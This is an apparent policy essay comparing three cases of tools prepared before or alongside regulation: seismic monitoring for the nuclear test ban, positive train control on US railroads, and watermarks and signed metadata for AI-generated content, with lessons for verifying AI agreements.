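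The AI Act requires developers to watch for bias in their data, but people disagree, for reasons of principle, about what fairness means. Software can calculate how often a hiring system rejects men and women, but it cannot settle whether the employer owes them equal rates of acceptance or equal rates of error. Reuel, Soder and colleagues reject techno-solutionism, describe technical work as only one part of governance, and want engineers to collaborate with lawyers, social scientists and the public.

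That reply works for anyone who keeps to it, but it does not address the worry that tools will absorb money and attention that politics needs. Steinhardt argues that technology sometimes makes the political fight unnecessary. In Steinhardt's view, cheap wind and solar power have probably done more than anything else to reduce carbon emissions, because they made clean energy the profitable choice. If safety checks became cheap enough, AI companies might run them without a law. But governments, including Germany's, helped make solar power cheap by subsidizing it for years, and they did so because people had campaigned for it.

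## Seismic monitoring built before the nuclear test ban

Scientists worked for almost forty years on ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments agreed to ban them all in 1996. When diplomats began writing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, seismologists from both sides of the Cold War had already designed a monitoring network and tested it worldwide twice. This history is therefore a long and well-documented trial of the idea that researchers should prepare the means of enforcing a rule before anyone adopts it.

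### The Geneva experts and Vela Uniform

On September 19, 1957, the United States exploded a 1.7-kiloton nuclear device, Rainier, deep enough under Nevada to contain all its radioactive products. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.) Outsiders could detect an explosion in the open air by its sound, radio waves and fallout, but they could detect one like Rainier only by how it shook the ground.

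People disagreed from the start about how far away Rainier could be detected. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which made the bombs, announced that nobody had detected it beyond 400 km. After scientists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 km based on a recording from Alaska, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by an Italian seismologist who took part in much of the later work. The new figure was also doubtful, because the Alaskan instrument had recorded many other signals of about the same size that day.

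In July 1958, Soviet and Western scientists met in Geneva for the Conference of Experts to work out whether a test ban could be policed. The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 land stations, each with about ten seismic sensors. This network would correctly identify about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviet side expected to number about 20 a year and the Americans 100. The difference mattered a great deal to the Soviet government, which did not want foreign inspectors on its soil.

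Nobody built the proposed seismic monitoring network. In 1963 the US, the UK and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but left underground testing legal.

The US had meanwhile started funding better seismology. In 1959 the Defense Department gave the problem to its Advanced Research Projects Agency, whose program on underground tests was called Vela Uniform. The program supplied standardized seismographs to stations around the world and included seven underground nuclear explosions between 1963 and 1971. Engineers fired one of them, the 12-kiloton Shoal, in a part of Nevada with frequent earthquakes, so that seismologists could compare its signal with those of earthquakes in the same ground. Another, Sterling, tested a way to hide a nuclear test from seismographs. The team set it off inside a cavity that an earlier explosion had left in a Mississippi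 salt dome, and the signal was about 70 times weaker than if they had packed the bomb tightly in the salt.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Seismologists first look at depth. Many earthquakes start tens of kilometers down, far below any hole a weapons tester could drill. Some of the energy travels upward, bounces off the surface and follows the first wave to distant stations as an echo. The echo arrives roughly nine seconds after the first wave if the source is 30 km deep, but almost at the same time if the source is a bomb 500 meters down.

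Telling shallow earthquakes from explosions requires another test, which compares body waves, which pass through the Earth's interior, with surface waves, which travel along its surface. An explosion pushes outward in every direction from a small space for a fraction of a second, which produces strong body waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other over a larger area and for longer, which puts more of the energy into slow surface waves. Seismologists therefore give each event a body-wave magnitude (mb) and a surface-wave magnitude (Ms). On both scales, one unit means a tenfold difference in the size of the wave.

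Suppose two shallow events both have a body-wave magnitude of 5.0, but one has a surface-wave magnitude of 4.7 and the other 3.7. In the 1990s, analysts preparing for the treaty tried out this dividing line:

Ms = 1.25 × mb − 2.2

The line is at 1.25 × 5.0 − 2.2 = 4.05 for both events. The first event is above it, so analysts can set it aside as an earthquake. The second, whose surface waves are only a tenth as large, is below it, so it might be an explosion and is worth examining further.

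The method works less well for small events because their surface waves disappear into the background noise, and a cheater would choose a small explosion.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

After a meeting of seismologists in Geneva in July 1973, two young Swedish defense researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete and that they wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments. Sweden proposed one, and on July 22, 1976, the disarmament forum in Geneva, now the Conference on Disarmament, created the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members came from the United States, the Soviet Union, both Germanys and many other countries. They were to specify a network of stations, the communications between them, and the centers that would process the data.

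The group planned for every station to routinely send a short list of measurements, such as the time and size of each signal, and to send the far larger full recording only on request. At first the lists were to travel by telex over the network that weather services used. The group then ran three large technical tests, GSETT-1, 2 and 3, mostly using natural earthquakes.

| Test | Dates | Countries | Seismic stations | Data centers |
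|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1 | October to December 1984 | 37 | 75 | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington |
| GSETT-2 | April to June 1991 | 34 | 60 | The same three and Canberra |
| GSETT-3 | January 1995 to February 2000 | More than 50 | 130 in its second year | Arlington, Virginia |

The Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986), the official account, lists many things that went wrong in 1984. About a quarter of the stations' data reached none of the three centers. On average, at least one center received 89% of the data from stations in the northern hemisphere, but only 44% from those in the southern. Nearly half the messages contained irregularities, which staff spent hours fixing by hand, and one message arrived 24 times. A fourth center, in Lima, never became fully operational, partly because the lines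 to Peru could not carry the traffic.

The centers also produced different lists of seismic events. Over 49 days, Moscow listed 415, Stockholm 761 and Washington 757. The centers had received different messages and used different rules for deciding when a set of signals counted as an event. In the last two weeks they compared lists before publishing them, and the lists matched much more closely.

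For a test ban, the worst result was that neither method of identifying explosions worked well. For as many as 75% of events, the margin of error in the depth was larger than the estimated depth. Stockholm could calculate both magnitudes for at most 20% of the events above magnitude 4.5. However, the group designed the test to try out procedures and did not choose the stations for accuracy. A progress report from the Conference on Disarmament (1986) called the test very successful, which is reasonable if the aim was to find such faults before a treaty depended on the system.

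For the 1991 test, the group corrected several earlier problems. Most stations now sent full recordings as well as measurements, so the centers could check readings themselves, which improved the depth estimates. High-speed links connected the centers. According to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), fewer than 2% of 36,000 messages had format errors.

Bulletins due within seven days usually came a day or two late, and a few came more than two weeks late. Only about 40% of the events in the four centers' final bulletins appeared in all four. About half the stations were in or near Europe, so the network detected many European quarry blasts but covered Africa and South America sparsely. After fifteen years, the group had still not studied how to use its shared data to identify the source of a signal.

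In GSETT-3, a single prototype center replaced the four that kept disagreeing. The test was planned to have 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations, and by the second year 43 primary and 87 auxiliary stations were supplying data, according to a 1996 report to the Conference on Disarmament. The center started with seismic data and later took in other kinds. GSETT-3 began a year after the treaty negotiations started, so the experts could fit the test to the treaty as it was drafted. According to their final report to the Conference, they dropped stations that would not belong to the treaty's network and recruited ones that would.

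### What the treaty took over

The negotiators could build on the group's work, and their mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, required them to take it into account. Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary, wrote that seismic monitoring was more advanced than the other technologies in the draft treaty in large part because of the group.

The treaty provides for an International Monitoring System of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. Of the stations, 170 are seismic (50 primary and 120 auxiliary). The others detect sound in the oceans, detect very low-pitched sound in the air, or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The data go to a center in Vienna, which received its first software from the GSETT-3 prototype in a series of transfers that ended in early 2002. Many of the group's members went to work for the new organization or joined national delegations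 to it.

By June 30, 2025, the CTBTO, the treaty's preparatory body, had installed 301 stations, or 94% of the total, and certified 292 of them (CTBTO, 2025). It had certified only 26 of the 40 planned systems for detecting radioactive noble gases. These gases can seep out of the ground after an underground explosion and confirm that it was nuclear, which seismic waves alone cannot do.

The smallest explosion that the network can detect varies from place to place with noise and the density of stations. A 1996 comparison that Console cites put the worldwide threshold at about body-wave magnitude 4, and estimated that the 170 stations proposed in 1958 would have reached magnitude 3, where signals are ten times smaller. In 2012 the US National Research Council, in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, put the network's threshold well below one kiloton worldwide for explosions that nobody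 had tried to muffle. In 2006, more than 20 of the network's seismic stations had recorded a North Korean nuclear test of less than a kiloton, although the network was far from complete and North Korea had never signed the treaty.

### Did readiness bring the treaty about?

The end of the Cold War explains the timing of the treaty better than progress in seismology does. In 1982 the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden argued in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* that the technical means to police a ban down to very small explosions "unquestionably exist" and that the remaining issues were political. The GSETT-1 test suggests that they were somewhat optimistic, at least about a system run jointly by many countries. But even after that test, it took another decade to agree on a ban.

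The delegations disagreed about how the technical work related to a treaty. In March 1986 some wanted the group's future work to reflect the state of the test-ban talks, and considered the two "organically linked." Others replied that this was outside the group's technical responsibilities. The experts kept working without settling the question. Tying their work directly to the talks could well have stopped it, since there was so little progress toward a treaty.

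The political changes that followed did not depend on better seismographs. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992. Hall (2026) recounts in *30 years later* that the UN General Assembly voted unanimously in late 1993 for negotiations, which began in January 1994. Hall adds that they made serious progress only after states extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995.

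Readiness probably mattered more for how quickly the negotiators could finish, which took them about two and a half years. The Group of Scientific Experts had taken eight years to go from its first meeting to its first large trial. At that pace, a group founded in 1994 would have held its first large trial in 2002. By then India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, and the US Senate had voted the treaty down.

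That comparison overstates the time saved, because a group that expected a treaty soon would have had more money and worked faster. The negotiators also agreed on three other monitoring networks, for the oceans, low-pitched sound and radioactivity, without twenty years of preparation by an expert group for each, though they had the seismic network as a model. The early work probably saved the negotiators a few years, and a delay of that length in the 1990s may have been enough to lose the treaty.

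The partial ban of 1963 is better evidence that detection matters. Governments banned the tests they could detect from a distance and allowed underground tests, which they couldn't. But the nuclear powers also wanted to keep developing weapons, and doubts about detection gave them a respectable reason to continue underground.

### A working network without a treaty in force

The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, and its test ban negotiations ended in August 1996 without agreement. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, and countries began signing it in September. But the treaty enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in effect, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.

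Woo and Hoell point out in *Leveraging the CTBT's verification provisions for promoting entry-into-force* that verification was still a main objection when the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. This counts against the argument that a ready tool takes away an excuse. The treaty bans explosions of any size, and no network can detect every one, so an opponent can always object that a test could be too small or too well muffled to detect. A tool can resolve this objection only if governments first agree on the smallest violation it must detect.

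The monitoring network operates even though the test ban treaty is not in force. Signatories pay for it through the preparatory body, and states receive its data. Most states with nuclear weapons have also stopped testing, and the last known nuclear test was North Korea's in 2017. The monitoring makes it harder to test in secret, though nobody knows how many tests it has prevented.

### How far the precedent applies to AI

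*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), by Mauricio Baker, finds several likely similarities between verifying nuclear agreements and verifying AI agreements. In both cases, inspectors would have to check companies as well as governments, protect secrets, deal with well-funded cheaters, and keep count of equipment that also has ordinary uses. Baker expects states to accept only less costly verification for AI, at least while they treat its dangers as a low priority. The paper recommends starting with an incomplete verification system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they had the political will. The seismologists did much the same between 1976 and 1996.

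Physics helps much less with monitoring AI than with monitoring nuclear tests. An underground explosion sends waves through the whole planet, so North Korea's neighbors could record its tests without its permission. A computation sends out almost nothing comparable. Outsiders may be able to see a large data center from a satellite and estimate how much power it uses, but they cannot tell from this whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Verifying an agreement to limit AI development would therefore depend much more on access that the other side has to grant.

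Seismologists also had a stable signal to detect. A one-kiloton explosion in granite produces much the same waves now as it did in 1957, so each improvement in the instruments remained useful. By contrast, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling, so a monitoring system built around today's training runs could miss important ones a few years later.

Researchers could practice on earthquakes, which supplied the 1984 test with nearly 19 events a day, free and without exposing any secrets. Many of the stations already existed for ordinary research. Earthquake agencies later used the GSETT-3 bulletins to improve their own catalogs, so the work was also useful outside arms control. Testing a monitor for AI training, by contrast, requires real workloads from data centers, and companies have commercial reasons to keep those workloads private.

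The group also had official standing, which most builders of AI tools lack. Two researchers had the idea, but governments appointed the members, lent the stations and received the reports. When negotiations began, the diplomats in Geneva already knew the people who had designed the network, and some of those people were already advising their own governments' delegations.

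## Train control required by law after the 2008 Chatsworth crash

Positive train control (PTC) is a safety system that automatically slows or stops a train when its driver misses a signal or goes too fast. In 1970, US accident investigators first asked the government to look into requiring automatic train control, and one railroad was running a PTC system by the late 1980s. Congress required PTC in October 2008, 34 days after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people. It gave railroads until the end of 2015 to install the system, but they didn't finish until December 2020.

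When the law required train control after the 2008 Chatsworth crash, American railroads had a tested device, but nobody had yet made it work across the whole industry. The seismologists in Geneva were further along, with a tested network years before diplomats wanted one.

### How the system works

The U.S. Code (2008) defines PTC as a system designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering track where people are working, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position.

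A computer in the locomotive works out where the train is. Most freight railroads use GPS for this, while Amtrak's line between Washington and Boston has transponders fixed to the track. The computer looks up the train's position in a route database to find the slopes, curves, speed limits and signals ahead. It receives updates, such as a signal turning red, by radio from trackside equipment and the dispatcher's office. It continually calculates the train's stopping distance, and if the driver does not brake in time, it gives a warning and then applies the brakes.

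Suppose a freight train is approaching a red signal at 50 mph, or 22.4 meters per second, on level track. Assume that the brakes take 10 seconds to act, and then reduce the speed by 0.2 meters per second every second. The train needs:

22.4 × 10 + 22.4² ÷ (2 × 0.2) ≈ 1,480 meters

On level track, the train needs nearly a mile to stop. On a 1% downhill slope, gravity cancels about half of the braking force, and the stopping distance rises to about 2,730 meters (1.7 miles). The computer therefore has to account for the slope as well as the speed.

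The same calculation gives the highest safe speed at every point before the signal. Engineers call this set of speeds a braking curve. For this train on level track, the limit 500 meters from the signal is about 27 mph. A real curve also has to account for the train's weight and its distribution, brake wear and wheel grip. An overly cautious curve slows trains unnecessarily and reduces how many the line can carry, but with one that isn't cautious enough, a train may pass the signal.

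### Recommended since 1970

In 1922 federal regulators ordered 49 railroads to install simpler devices for stopping trains on about 5,000 miles of track. The devices were expensive to maintain, and regulators let railroads remove many of them as passenger traffic declined after the Second World War, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), the rule that put the PTC law into effect.

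In August 1969, two commuter trains collided near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot make rules, so it asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which can, to study whether to require automatic train control. After another collision, in 1986, the NTSB asked for a mandatory standard. It put the technology on its first list of most wanted safety improvements in 1990 and kept it there until Congress acted.

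From 1987 to 1993, Burlington Northern tested a train control system called ARES on 250 miles of track in northern Minnesota. The tests succeeded, but the railroad never extended the system widely because it was expensive and the technology was immature, according to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013), a review by Congress's audit office. Between 2000 and 2002, Amtrak installed a system on parts of its Washington–Boston line under a federal order tied to its new high-speed trains.

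The FRA reported to Congress on train control in 1994, 1999 and 2004, and found each time that the safety benefits did not justify the cost. According to estimates from the late 1990s in *Federal Railroad Safety Programs* (Peterman, 2008), equipping the largest railroads would cost $1.2 billion to $7.8 billion over 20 years, depending on how sophisticated the system was, and would prevent roughly $500 million to $850 million in accident costs.

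The FRA chose to encourage railroads to install train control rather than require it. It spent about $40 million on prototypes, and in 2005 it issued a performance standard for railroads that wanted to install a system. The railroads planned to do so very slowly.

### The crash and the law

On September 12, 2008, the driver of a Metrolink commuter train, who was sending text messages, passed a red signal in Chatsworth, a district of Los Angeles. The train ran onto a single track and hit a Union Pacific freight train head-on. The driver and 24 other people died, and 102 injured passengers went to local hospitals. The NTSB found that the texting had caused the crash and that the lack of positive train control (PTC) had contributed to it. The line also lacked the older kind of automatic stop, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018).

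Demand for PTC predated the crash. In January 2005 a freight train in Graniteville, South Carolina, ran through a switch left in the wrong position and hit a parked train, releasing chlorine gas that killed nine people. In October 2007 the House voted 377–38 for a rail safety bill that required the largest railroads to install PTC by the end of 2014, with a possible two-year extension. The Senate passed its own version on August 1, 2008, six weeks before Chatsworth. According to Peterman, that version set a deadline of 2018 and applied to railroads with inadequate safety records. The Bush administration called a fixed deadline arbitrary and said the technology was not yet proven. The railroads' trade association also opposed a fixed date.

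After the crash, the two chambers agreed on a single bill in less than three weeks, and President Bush signed it on October 16. In Kingdon's terms, the policy window opened after both chambers had already passed versions of the proposal. Public alarm probably sped up the law and made it stricter, since the final deadline of December 31, 2015 was three years earlier than the one in the Senate's version.

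The law covered main lines with regular passenger trains and the large railroads' busier freight lines that carried chlorine or other poisonous gases. It also required the systems to be interoperable, so that one railroad's locomotives would respond to the PTC system on another railroad's track.

### What the trials had settled

By 2008 experts largely agreed on what PTC should do. In 1999 a working group of railroads, unions, suppliers and officials had listed its core functions. Congress later adopted nearly the same list, adding protection against misplaced switches, which Graniteville had lacked. The trials had shown that a computer could reliably stop a train. In 2006 the FRA approved a system for 35 sections of the BNSF Railway, the successor to Burlington Northern. By the time Congress took up the bill, the four biggest freight railroads had all chosen Wabtec's core technology.

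BNSF's experience is the best evidence that early work saved time. GAO interviewed four big freight railroads in 2013, and only BNSF still expected to meet the 2015 deadline. The other three expected to finish in 2017 or later. BNSF gave its long experience with PTC as one reason, and it had been developing its current system since 2003.

The trials had not shown what a national system would cost. Soon after the crash, a motion before the board of LA Metro, the Los Angeles transit agency, cited an NTSB estimate of $2.3 billion for 100,000 miles of track, or $23,000 a mile. By 2018 the FRA expected about $14 billion to be spent on 60,000 miles, or roughly $233,000 a mile, ten times as much. Some of the FRA's earlier estimates had been much closer, but even the highest was too low.

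### Why it took until December 2020

Railroads had to equip about 18,000 locomotives and install 38,000 trackside radio units. By the end of 2012 they had installed about a third of the radio units but fully equipped fewer than 1% of the locomotives. PTC had more than 20 major components, and many of them did not exist when the law passed. For example, most freight railroads expected to wait until 2014 for the final version of the server that connects the dispatching office to the trains. Some railroads took locomotives out of service to install what was ready, knowing they would have to do it again when the software was finished. Only a few suppliers had staff who understood both railroads and the new technology.

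The system also needed radio frequencies. Seven freight railroads jointly owned a company with licenses in the right band, but the Federal Communications Commission told commuter railroads to get theirs from existing license holders, which was difficult in big cities. In 2013 the commission asked railroads to stop building antenna towers that had not gone through environmental review, which included notifying Native American tribes. FRA officials told GAO that they had not anticipated this problem.

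Commuter railroads, which are mostly public bodies, needed at least $2 billion for PTC, but the recession had cut the state and local taxes that usually pay for their equipment. The federal government eventually provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans to railroads and other applicants. The FRA had only ten PTC specialists and one supervisor to review safety plans from 37 railroads, and it expected each plan to contain hundreds of pages of technical detail.

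Testing was slow because equipment that had worked in the laboratory sometimes behaved differently on the track. Amtrak had already experienced this in Michigan, where it first demonstrated a PTC system in 1996 but did not put it into service until five years later.

Interoperability was probably the hardest problem, because no railroad could solve it alone. Commuter trains often run on freight railroads' tracks, and freight railroads run on each other's. In all, 227 pairs of track owners and visiting railroads had to make their systems work together. Progressive Railroading reported that only 38 pairs had done so by the end of March 2019. Even BNSF, which was ahead of most others, was likely to need an extension because other companies' trains on its lines were not ready. Before 2008, the FRA had sponsored a project in Illinois to develop a single open design for all railroads, but the design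 did not prove viable and the promised standards never came.

In May 2015, an Amtrak train entered a 50-mph curve in Philadelphia at 106 mph and derailed, killing eight passengers. The NTSB said positive train control (PTC) would have prevented it. That October, Congress moved the PTC deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had installed all their equipment and obtained their radio frequencies. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 required miles on December 29, 2020, two days before the last deadline.

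The head of the commuter railroads' association said in 2015 that the original deadline was "never a realistic" one, according to Metro Magazine. That seems right, although the railroads would also have missed the Senate's later date of 2018. Without any deadline they would almost certainly have taken longer, because before the law they had planned to install PTC only as money became available.

### Proven on one railroad

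A tool can work well in trials and still be years away from use across an industry. ARES showed that one railroad could control its trains on 250 miles of its own track, but a trial by one railroad could not test whether dozens could agree on a common system, share enough radio frequencies and buy thousands of parts from the same few suppliers. The seismologists' trials exposed such problems early because they involved many countries from the start.

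Most tools for verifying AI training are at best as far along as ARES was in Minnesota. If a monitor works in one company's data center, a useful next step would be to test it with several companies, different makes of chip and an outside inspector. This might show which standards and suppliers are missing while there is still time to fix that.

### The economists' objection

In 2009 the FRA estimated that, at a 3% discount rate, PTC would cost $13.2 billion over 20 years, about 20 times its safety benefits of $674 million. GAO did not trust the exact figures, partly because some of the data were up to ten years old, but agreed that the costs probably outweighed the benefits. Reason's *The Wrong Lessons From the Metro-North Train Crash* recounts a 2011 House hearing at which Cass Sunstein, who oversaw regulation for President Obama, was asked which federal rules clearly failed a cost-benefit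 test. Sunstein answered, "There is only one big one that comes to mind," and named PTC.

The FRA estimated that PTC could have saved an average of seven lives a year between 1987 and 1997. At that rate, it would save 140 lives in 20 years at a cost of about $94 million each, not counting the injuries and damage it would also prevent. The Transportation Department valued a life saved at about $6 million at the time. About 95% of rail deaths involve trespassers or vehicles at road crossings, which PTC does not address, so railroads and states might have saved many more people by spending the same money on crossings.

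Ellig and Horney (2016), in *Preventing a Regulatory Train Wreck*, blame the way Congress makes such laws. A federal agency has to compare the costs and benefits of a major rule and consider alternatives, but Congress can require a rule without doing either. In this case, though, the FRA had already given Congress three reports with unfavorable figures, and Congress decided that safety was worth the price.

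*Positive Train Control*, by Resor, Smith and Patel, estimated PTC's commercial benefits at $2.2 billion to $3.8 billion a year, which would easily have paid for the system. But most of those benefits depend on an advanced version that tracks every train continuously and helps dispatchers fit more trains onto a line. Railroads instead added a simpler version on top of their existing signals, partly because this was the more feasible way to meet the deadline. The Congressional Research Service expected the simpler version to bring railroads little or no business benefit, so they may have lost much of the return by rushing to comply.

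The estimated benefits of positive train control (PTC) may be too low, because past accidents are a poor guide to rare disasters. The Graniteville train leaked about 60 tons of chlorine in a small town and killed nine people, and a similar leak in a large city could kill far more. Still, if each life is valued at $6 million, PTC would have to prevent roughly 2,000 additional deaths over 20 years for its benefits to match its costs, which is possible but a lot to assume.

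The economists seem to be right that the law cost too much for the safety it provided. But Congress passed it despite their figures after the crash killed 25 people, and the years before 2008 would have been better used to make the system cheaper and agree on a common standard.

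## Watermarks and labels for AI-generated content

Governments that wanted labels on AI-generated content had much less to build on than Congress did in 2008, when it required train control and a tested device already existed. On July 20, 2023, OpenAI withdrew a tool for recognizing AI-written text because it was too inaccurate. In OpenAI's own tests, the tool had caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. On July 21, the White House announced that seven AI companies, including OpenAI, had promised to develop ways to tell users when content came from AI.

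OpenAI's tool looked for signs of machine writing in unmarked text. Governments now rely on AI companies to mark content as their systems produce it. The mark can be a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the text, image or sound itself, or provenance metadata, which is a signed record attached to the file.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Often several tokens would work equally well, and a random number determines which one the model uses. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A watermark replaces the random number with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices follow it.

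The easiest version to work through comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. At each position, the key and the preceding word divide the vocabulary into a "green" part and a "red" part, and the model leans toward green. If the two parts are equal, a person who doesn't know the key will use green words about half the time. For a text of T words, the test subtracts the T/2 green words expected by chance from the actual number and divides by the standard deviation:

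z = (green words − T/2) ÷ √(T/4)

If 130 of 200 words are green:

z = (130 − 100) ÷ √50 ≈ 4.2

A human writer would reach 130 green words by luck about once in 75,000 texts. A school system that checked a million honest essays and accused everyone who reached 130 would wrongly accuse about 13 students. Lowering the threshold to 115 would catch more cheats, but it would also wrongly accuse about 20,000 students.

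Each AI company has its own key, so a teacher who wants to know whether any AI wrote an essay has to run many tests. With 50 companies' detectors and the stricter threshold, the million honest essays would produce more than 600 false alarms. The calculation also assumes that each word is an independent draw. Text that repeats phrases or quotes an AI-written passage breaks this assumption, so the true error rate could be higher.

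Stricter thresholds cause the detector to miss more watermarked text. Suppose watermarked text averages 65% green words, and the detector reports a match only when z is at least 4.

| Length in words | Green words needed | Green words expected | Share of watermarked texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 65 | 17% |
| 200 | 129 | 130 | 59% |
| 400 | 240 | 260 | 98% |

The 65% figure is illustrative, because the true share depends on what the text is about. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only suitable next word is "Mathematica", so watermarking cannot affect the word choice. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry weaker watermarks than essays or stories of the same length. Editing and paraphrasing also weaken detection, because the new words are not chosen with the key. Anthropic expects a watermark to survive light editing but not a complete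 rewrite.

### SynthID and the missing error rates

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text is the best-known text watermark in use, and Anthropic has adopted a version of it for Claude. To choose each word, the model draws several candidates according to their usual probabilities, a secret key gives each one a random-looking score, and a knockout tournament based on those scores picks the winner. The key favors different words in different places, rather than a fixed "green" half of the vocabulary, so over many choices each word should come up about as often as it would have without the watermark. Anthropic traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

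The largest published test of SynthID-Text, reported in *Nature* in 2024, covered nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini. Google watermarked the responses to some users and compared how often people clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on marked and unmarked responses. The difference was not statistically significant, and human raters who saw both kinds side by side did not notice a drop in quality.

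That is good evidence that watermarks don't spoil the writing, but it doesn't show how often a detector is right about the emails and essays people submit. Anthropic's announcement gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. In August 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had built a watermark for ChatGPT that was 99.9% effective on long enough passages, according to internal documents. A detector that flagged every text would catch 100% of watermarked passages, so the 99.9% figure is hard to use without knowing how many human texts the detector also flags.

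Google also uses SynthID on images, audio and video, which have more room for a mark than text does. A photograph has millions of pixel values that software can shift slightly without anyone noticing, while a short email has perhaps a hundred words, many of them with no good substitute.

### Signed metadata

The main standard for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers and software companies. When a program creates an image, it records which tool made it, adds a short code calculated from the image data, and signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public certificate to confirm who signed the record. If someone has since altered the image, the code no longer matches the image data.

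A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a watermark, because nobody can produce one by luck. An outsider would have to steal the signing key or trick the signing program. But the signed record is easy to lose. Taking a screenshot, re-saving the file or converting it to another format can remove it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Text copied into an email has no file to attach the record to.

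Platforms may also fail to show viewers the provenance metadata that a file carries. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real.

The two methods cover some of each other's weaknesses. A watermark can survive a screenshot that removes the metadata, while metadata is unambiguous when it is still there. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) concludes that in most cases no single technique is good enough, and requires both for images, audio and video.

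### From a promise to a legal duty

The voluntary White House commitments of July 2023 called for marking AI-generated sound and images, but not text. This applied only to systems that a company introduced after it had developed a way to mark their output, so a company without a method was not yet committed to marking anything. Google released its SynthID watermark for images in August 2023.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, made marking compulsory, including for text. Article 50 requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form and ensure that the marks can be detected. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it visibly. The same applies to AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

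Companies had two years to prepare but learned most of the details in the last two months. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) announced the final code on June 10, 53 days before the duties began on August 2. The Commission's guidelines explaining Article 50 followed on July 20. At that point, the Commission had approved only their content and planned to adopt them formally once all the translations were finished (European Commission, 2026).

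*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, also gave systems already on sale before August 2 four more months to meet the marking requirement. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The shorter delay for marking suggests that the tools for it, whatever their faults, were much closer to usable than what the high-risk rules required.

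California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers images, video and audio, and was due to take effect in January 2026. A second law, AB 853, moved the date to August 2, the same day as the EU's rules. State Senator Josh Becker had worked with EU lawmakers on the rules, according to *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026). Less than two months later, California rewrote the Act through SB 1000.

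| Duty | Applies from | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| EU: mark the output of new AI systems | August 2, 2026 | No delay |
| EU: label deepfakes and some published text | August 2, 2026 | No delay |
| EU: mark the output of systems already on sale | December 2, 2026 | Four months late |
| EU code: make different companies' watermark detectors work together | February 2, 2027 | Binds only companies that signed the code |
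| California: mark images, video and audio, and offer a free checking tool | August 2, 2026 | Seven months late; rewritten on September 30 |
| California: duties for large platforms and sites that host AI systems | January 1, 2027 | Added in 2025 |
| California: duties for makers of cameras and other recording devices | January 1, 2028 | Added in 2025 |

By early December 2026, the EU's marking duties applied to both new and old systems. A company that ignores them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). In California, SB 1000 extended the law to small companies by removing a threshold of one million monthly users. It also dropped a requirement to offer users a visible label (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026).

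### What "technically feasible" means

Both laws limit their requirements to what is technically feasible. The AI Act requires marks to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable "as far as this is technically feasible." California requires, to the extent technically feasible, a hidden mark that is permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, a standard that ordinary metadata clearly does not meet. In its SB 1000 findings, quoted by TechInformed, the legislature acknowledges that "AI provenance technology is still developing."

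Under the European Commission's guidelines (2026), a solution is feasible if a company can implement it with technology that already exists and is on the market. Feasibility does not depend on a particular company's resources, so a small firm cannot argue that a solution is infeasible because it lacks engineers, but the cost of the solution does count. Companies must also update their methods as the state of the art improves, though the state of the art does not include experimental research.

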